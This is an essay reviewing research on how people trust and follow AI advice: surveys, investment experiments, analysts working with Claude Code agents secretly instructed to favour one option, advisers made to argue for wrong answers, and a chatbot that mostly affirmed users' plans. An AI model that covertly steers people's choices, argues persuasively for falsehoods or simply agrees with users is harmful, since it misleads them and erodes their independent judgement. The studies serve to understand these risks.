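Survey respondents who are asked only whether they "trust AI" must decide for themselves what the question covers. One may think of a chatbot's recipes, another of self-driving cars, and a third of AI companies' motives. If trust is relative to a contract, as Jacovi and Miller argue, each respondent has to supply their own contract. Trust could then appear to fall from one year to the next only because the news has made people think of a different product. Answers would be easier to interpret if the question named the system, the task and the possible harm.

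About 6% of Americans used AI every day for both work and personal life. They trusted every institution in the survey, including AI companies, more than the general public did. Their experience with AI may have led to that trust, but they may also have been more trusting before they used it, since nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

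The survey also asked about dependence. Some 56% of respondents worried that people would become unable to think for themselves, and roughly a fifth of this group said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Among the other 44%, the share was roughly a third. Altogether, that makes

$$0.56\times 0.20 + 0.44\times 0.33 \approx 26\%$$

of respondents, and more than half of them were not worried about dependence. The people who would miss AI most are therefore less likely to worry about relying on it. This fits the fear of Bertino and colleagues that people who hand over more pay less attention. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people who find AI useful both use it more and think better of it.

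### Preferring a human and following the machine

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people sometimes trusted advice from computers too little, known as algorithm aversion, and sometimes too much, which some researchers call algorithm appreciation. Asking people which adviser they prefer doesn't show which will happen, because they may follow an adviser they would not have chosen.

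Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, ran three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, described in HeadTopics' *ロンドン大学シティ研究*. Participants first said whether they would rather have advice from a human or an AI. They then judged an investment using information about it, received advice from one or the other, chosen at random, and could revise their judgment. They did this several times and gained or lost real money. Most preferred human advice, and those who didn't trust AI at all strongly preferred it. But AI advice changed people's decisions about as much as human advice did.

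It can be reasonable to give some weight to a distrusted adviser. Suppose an investor and her adviser each estimate what an investment will return, and their errors are independent and average out to zero. If $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of her errors and $\sigma_a^2$ the variance of the adviser's, the most accurate combination gives the adviser's estimate a weight of

$$w = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_a^2}.$$

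If a person and an AI adviser are equally accurate, she should move her estimate halfway towards the AI's. If the AI's error variance is four times hers, she should still move a fifth of the way. So a person who distrusts AI but changes her mind after hearing an AI's advice has not necessarily contradicted herself.

It is harder to explain why she would change her answer as much for the AI as for a human. She should give the AI less weight if she thinks it is less accurate, but her preference for a human may have had nothing to do with accuracy. She may enjoy dealing with people or dislike AI companies, and still think a machine is good with figures. In that case, her stated distrust and her behaviour concern different things, which can also happen in a survey.

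Dislike of AI didn't protect people from its influence in another setting either. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants wrote with an AI about how a distant policy risk might affect them. Among people with unfavourable views of AI, those who did this felt the risk was 0.53 standard deviations closer than a comparison group given a vignette did. Among people with favourable views, the effect was 0.30, and the two effects didn't differ significantly. However, the feeling of closeness was also self-reported, and the evidence that attitudes changed was weaker.

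People may also fail to notice that advice has influenced them. HeadTopics mentions an earlier experiment in which 80% of participants said ChatGPT's advice had not affected their moral judgments, although their decisions suggested otherwise. But participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) seem to have noticed. An AI that adapted its advice to each participant's situation changed their decisions, and their average rating of its influence rose from 4.46 to 5.20. None of the other seven measures of how they saw the AI changed significantly.

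### Fifty analysts with biased agents

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested whether professional expertise makes people more independent of AI. According to Mediafax, 50 analysts with experience of causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) worked with Claude Code to assess an advisory programme for farms and recommend whether a fictional cooperative should expand it.

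The job included four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. One was whether to measure productivity by the harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. For each choice, the researchers tossed a virtual coin to pick an option and secretly instructed the agent to favour it. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and concede if the evidence went against it.

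The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice, from 92% for the measure of productivity to 81% for which farms to count. If the agents backed the two options equally often, an option's chance of selection was higher with the agent's support by

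$$0.86 - (1-0.86) = 72$$

percentage points on average.

Analysts who had stated an opinion before the agent made its case switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. If agreement and disagreement were equally common, these analysts ended up with the agent's option about 77% of the time, the average of 94% and 60%. That is below the overall 86%, so analysts who hadn't stated an opinion must have followed the agent even more often. Forming a view first may have given some protection, but these analysts may also have been more knowledgeable or more stubborn.

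Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake in the usual sense. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* fairly points out that accepting a sensible argument doesn't mean giving up one's intellectual independence. But a coin toss had determined which argument the analyst heard, so the agent's preference was no evidence that its option was better.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one explanation of their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% said where the arguments came from. Fifty-two percent said the final recommendation was more their own judgment than the agent's. The agent had influenced these analysts about as much as those who gave it more credit.

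The 52% concerns the final recommendation, whereas the 86% concerns the choices of method. The agent had much less effect on the recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't. The difference was significant in a simple one-sided test (p = 0.037), but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for some of the analysts' characteristics (p = 0.069). When they made the recommendation, the analysts had numerical results and a threshold for success to guide them. Many could reasonably feel that the recommendation was theirs, although the agent had helped choose the methods that produced those results.

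Herdağdelen and colleagues strengthened the agents' preferences so that they could measure the effect. An ordinary agent may have weaker preferences or present both options, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often analysts follow AI in their normal work. The experiment covered only one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8.

It also doesn't show that the analysts would have done better alone. Three of the 50 who worked with an agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without one. The median time was 65 minutes with an agent and 90 minutes without. Those 11 had less experience on average, so the agent can't account for all of these differences. But an analyst who follows a competent agent may lose some independence and still produce better work.

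The larger risk is that many analysts will use the same model. Agreement between 20 research teams is good evidence if they choose their methods independently, but if they all accept the same agent's preferences, their agreement may only reflect those preferences. Earlier work by Miao and colleagues on immigration data showed that the choice between two standard measures could change the sign of the result.

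An agent's default method can also be wrong. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) asked 11 models to write code for tasks such as predicting which children reported to a welfare hotline were most at risk. The hotline needs to know the risk if nobody intervenes, but past records are misleading because some children were safer only after the agency stepped in. Without a hint about this problem, the six older models never wrote suitable code for the child-welfare task, and the five newer ones did so in 23% of their responses. In another 57%, the newer models mentioned the problem but didn't address it in their code.

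When the prompt explained in ordinary language how the agency's decisions affected the records, the newer models wrote suitable code almost every time. No analysts took part, so the results don't show how many people would have accepted the faulty code. But they suggest an expert can contribute more by explaining the situation at the start than by waiting to approve a method.

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should present arguments for both options, ask for the expert's opinion first, and leave certain decisions to people. Asking first probably won't be enough, because many analysts abandoned an opinion they had already expressed. Presenting arguments for both options addresses the cause more directly, though the experiment didn't compare these remedies.

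### Higher ratings and unchanged donations

Stated trust can also be higher than behaviour suggests. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (November 2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told them truthfully which kind of adviser they had.

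Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisers by 0.92 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for the AI was higher than about 82% of the ratings for humans. Participants also found the AI more rational and more convincing, but their donations didn't differ significantly between the AI and the human advisers.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Another participant | No adviser |
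|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Advisers who suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Advisers who affirmed the participant's plans | 87% | 47% | – |

The table suggests that greater trust made so little difference because the AI usually supported what people already wanted to do. When either kind of adviser suggested an amount, the averages were also almost the same. Even someone who trusts an adviser completely won't change her plans if the adviser approves of them. The analysts' agents, by contrast, were told to take a side, often one the analyst disagreed with.

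ChatGPT-5.5 had a preference of its own. When the researchers asked it directly for a decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but it was much less demanding in conversation. Testing a model in isolation can therefore misrepresent the advice it will give people.

The ratings may partly reflect how much advisers agreed with participants. Participants who thought their adviser agreed with and reassured them also tended to consider it less manipulative, whether it was a human or an AI. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 95 people explained why they preferred one AI adviser to others, and 31 said it matched their own thinking, values or choices. Agreement can be a sign of good advice, but an adviser that always agrees will get the same praise without giving any information.

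The comparison also gave the AI an advantage, because the human advisers were other participants with no special training, who wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the AI. People might not have preferred the AI to a professional adviser. About a third of those with a human adviser didn't believe they had been talking to a person, but the main results were the same without them.

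The finding that donations didn't change is less firm than the finding about ratings. People who talked to the AI gave £4.60 less on average than those who had no adviser. Based on the reported test, the data are compatible with anything from about £10 less to £1 more. A drop of several pounds would matter if millions of people asked a chatbot about giving to charity. Maier and colleagues' Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence of no difference between these two groups, and somewhat stronger evidence that the AI and human advisers had the same effect.

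Other experiments on advice about moral choices have had mixed results. Maier and colleagues cite one in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI, and another in which people behaved more generously after advice from a human than after advice from an AI. The content of the advice and how hard the adviser pushes it may matter more than general trust in the source.

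### Following an adviser that has failed

In a virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced, a robot guided participants through a burning building. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* reports that nearly three in five followed it into mortal danger, even after watching it lose its way and admit mistakes. If people base their trust in a machine on experience, seeing it fail should make them less willing to follow it.

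The danger was simulated, so participants could follow the robot out of curiosity without risking anything. The share who followed it also does not show by itself that they ignored the robot's mistakes. The mistakes had a large effect if nine in ten people would have followed a robot that had made none, but no effect if only three in five would have.

Jones and colleagues varied an adviser's record, which makes the effect of failure easier to measure. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was really GPT-4.5 instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. After each of these, students learned whether their own updated answer was correct.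 In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the student's original answer.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Rated reliability (1–7) | How often students thought it was wrong (1–7) | Students who adopted its fifth answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 4.6 | 80% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 5.6 | 61% |

Students whose adviser had always been wrong rated it as much less reliable and were less likely to follow it. But 61% still adopted its fifth answer, while Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The fifth question was the one each student had been least certain about, so many may have had little other basis for an answer.

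In this experiment, people's statements about the adviser reflected its record more accurately than their behaviour did, although researchers often treat behaviour as the truer measure of trust because people can say things without consequence. A student could know that an adviser was unreliable and still find its latest argument convincing, perhaps because she was judging the argument itself, which a language model can make sound good whether or not it is true. Jones and colleagues found no significant advantage for true answers over false ones in the fifth conversation.

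Students could tell that the adviser was often wrong, but not why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, even when the adviser had been deliberately wrong every time. These explanations call for different responses, because an adviser that makes mistakes about physics may still be useful for another subject, whereas one that intends to mislead could do so in any subject.

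### How trust is earned without feedback

People needed feedback to learn this. In the figures Jones and colleagues emphasise from their four experiments, people who were told whether their answers were correct adopted a consistently helpful AI's answer 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful AI's answer 21% of the time. Without feedback, people did so 38% and 48% of the time, which Jones and colleagues interpret as no advantage for the helpful AI. The rates with feedback are lower than those in the table, probably because the later experiments ended with questions on which people felt confident.

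Without feedback on its answers, a person may have a hundred conversations with a chatbot about diet or a difficult colleague and learn that it is pleasant and quick, but not how often it is right. Length of use is therefore a poor measure of earned trust unless users find out about the errors.

Plausible AI answers can make people less aware of how little they know. TecnoAndroid describes research by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro with 3,132 people, who could always answer "I don't know" to difficult questions. When an AI gave them deliberately wrong hints, they used that option much less, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

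Students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment also trusted their adviser before it had any record. Those whose adviser was always right adopted its answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% by the fourth. In the other two groups, the rate fell by more than 20 points. The instructions didn't identify the adviser as an AI and warned that it might be wrong, so AI's reputation alone can't explain the high starting rate.

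What a person expected at the start affects how much four failures should change her mind. By Laplace's rule, someone who knows nothing about an adviser should put the chance that it is right next time at

$$\frac{0+1}{4+2}=\frac16$$

after four wrong answers. With only two options, she should pick the one it argues against. Now suppose she arrives with a confident belief, equivalent to having seen similar advisers get nine answers right and one wrong. After four more wrong answers, she should still expect the next to be right with probability

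$$\frac{9}{10+4}\approx 0.64.$$

She could reasonably follow the adviser again if she had no idea of the answer herself. If she made a mistake, it was assuming that this adviser was like the earlier ones.

In the fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a record of helpful advice increased the AI's influence more than the human's. People therefore do respond to evidence about machines. But because they tend to rely on an AI before they have any evidence, the most useful evidence is often about its failures, and users are poorly placed to collect it.

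Someone else can sometimes check an AI's accuracy for the people who use it. For example, a hospital could audit its triage system and tell the nurses the results. But no auditor can supply the right answer to a question about a career or a quarrel with a friend, and the outcome may come years later, for reasons that have little to do with the AI's advice.
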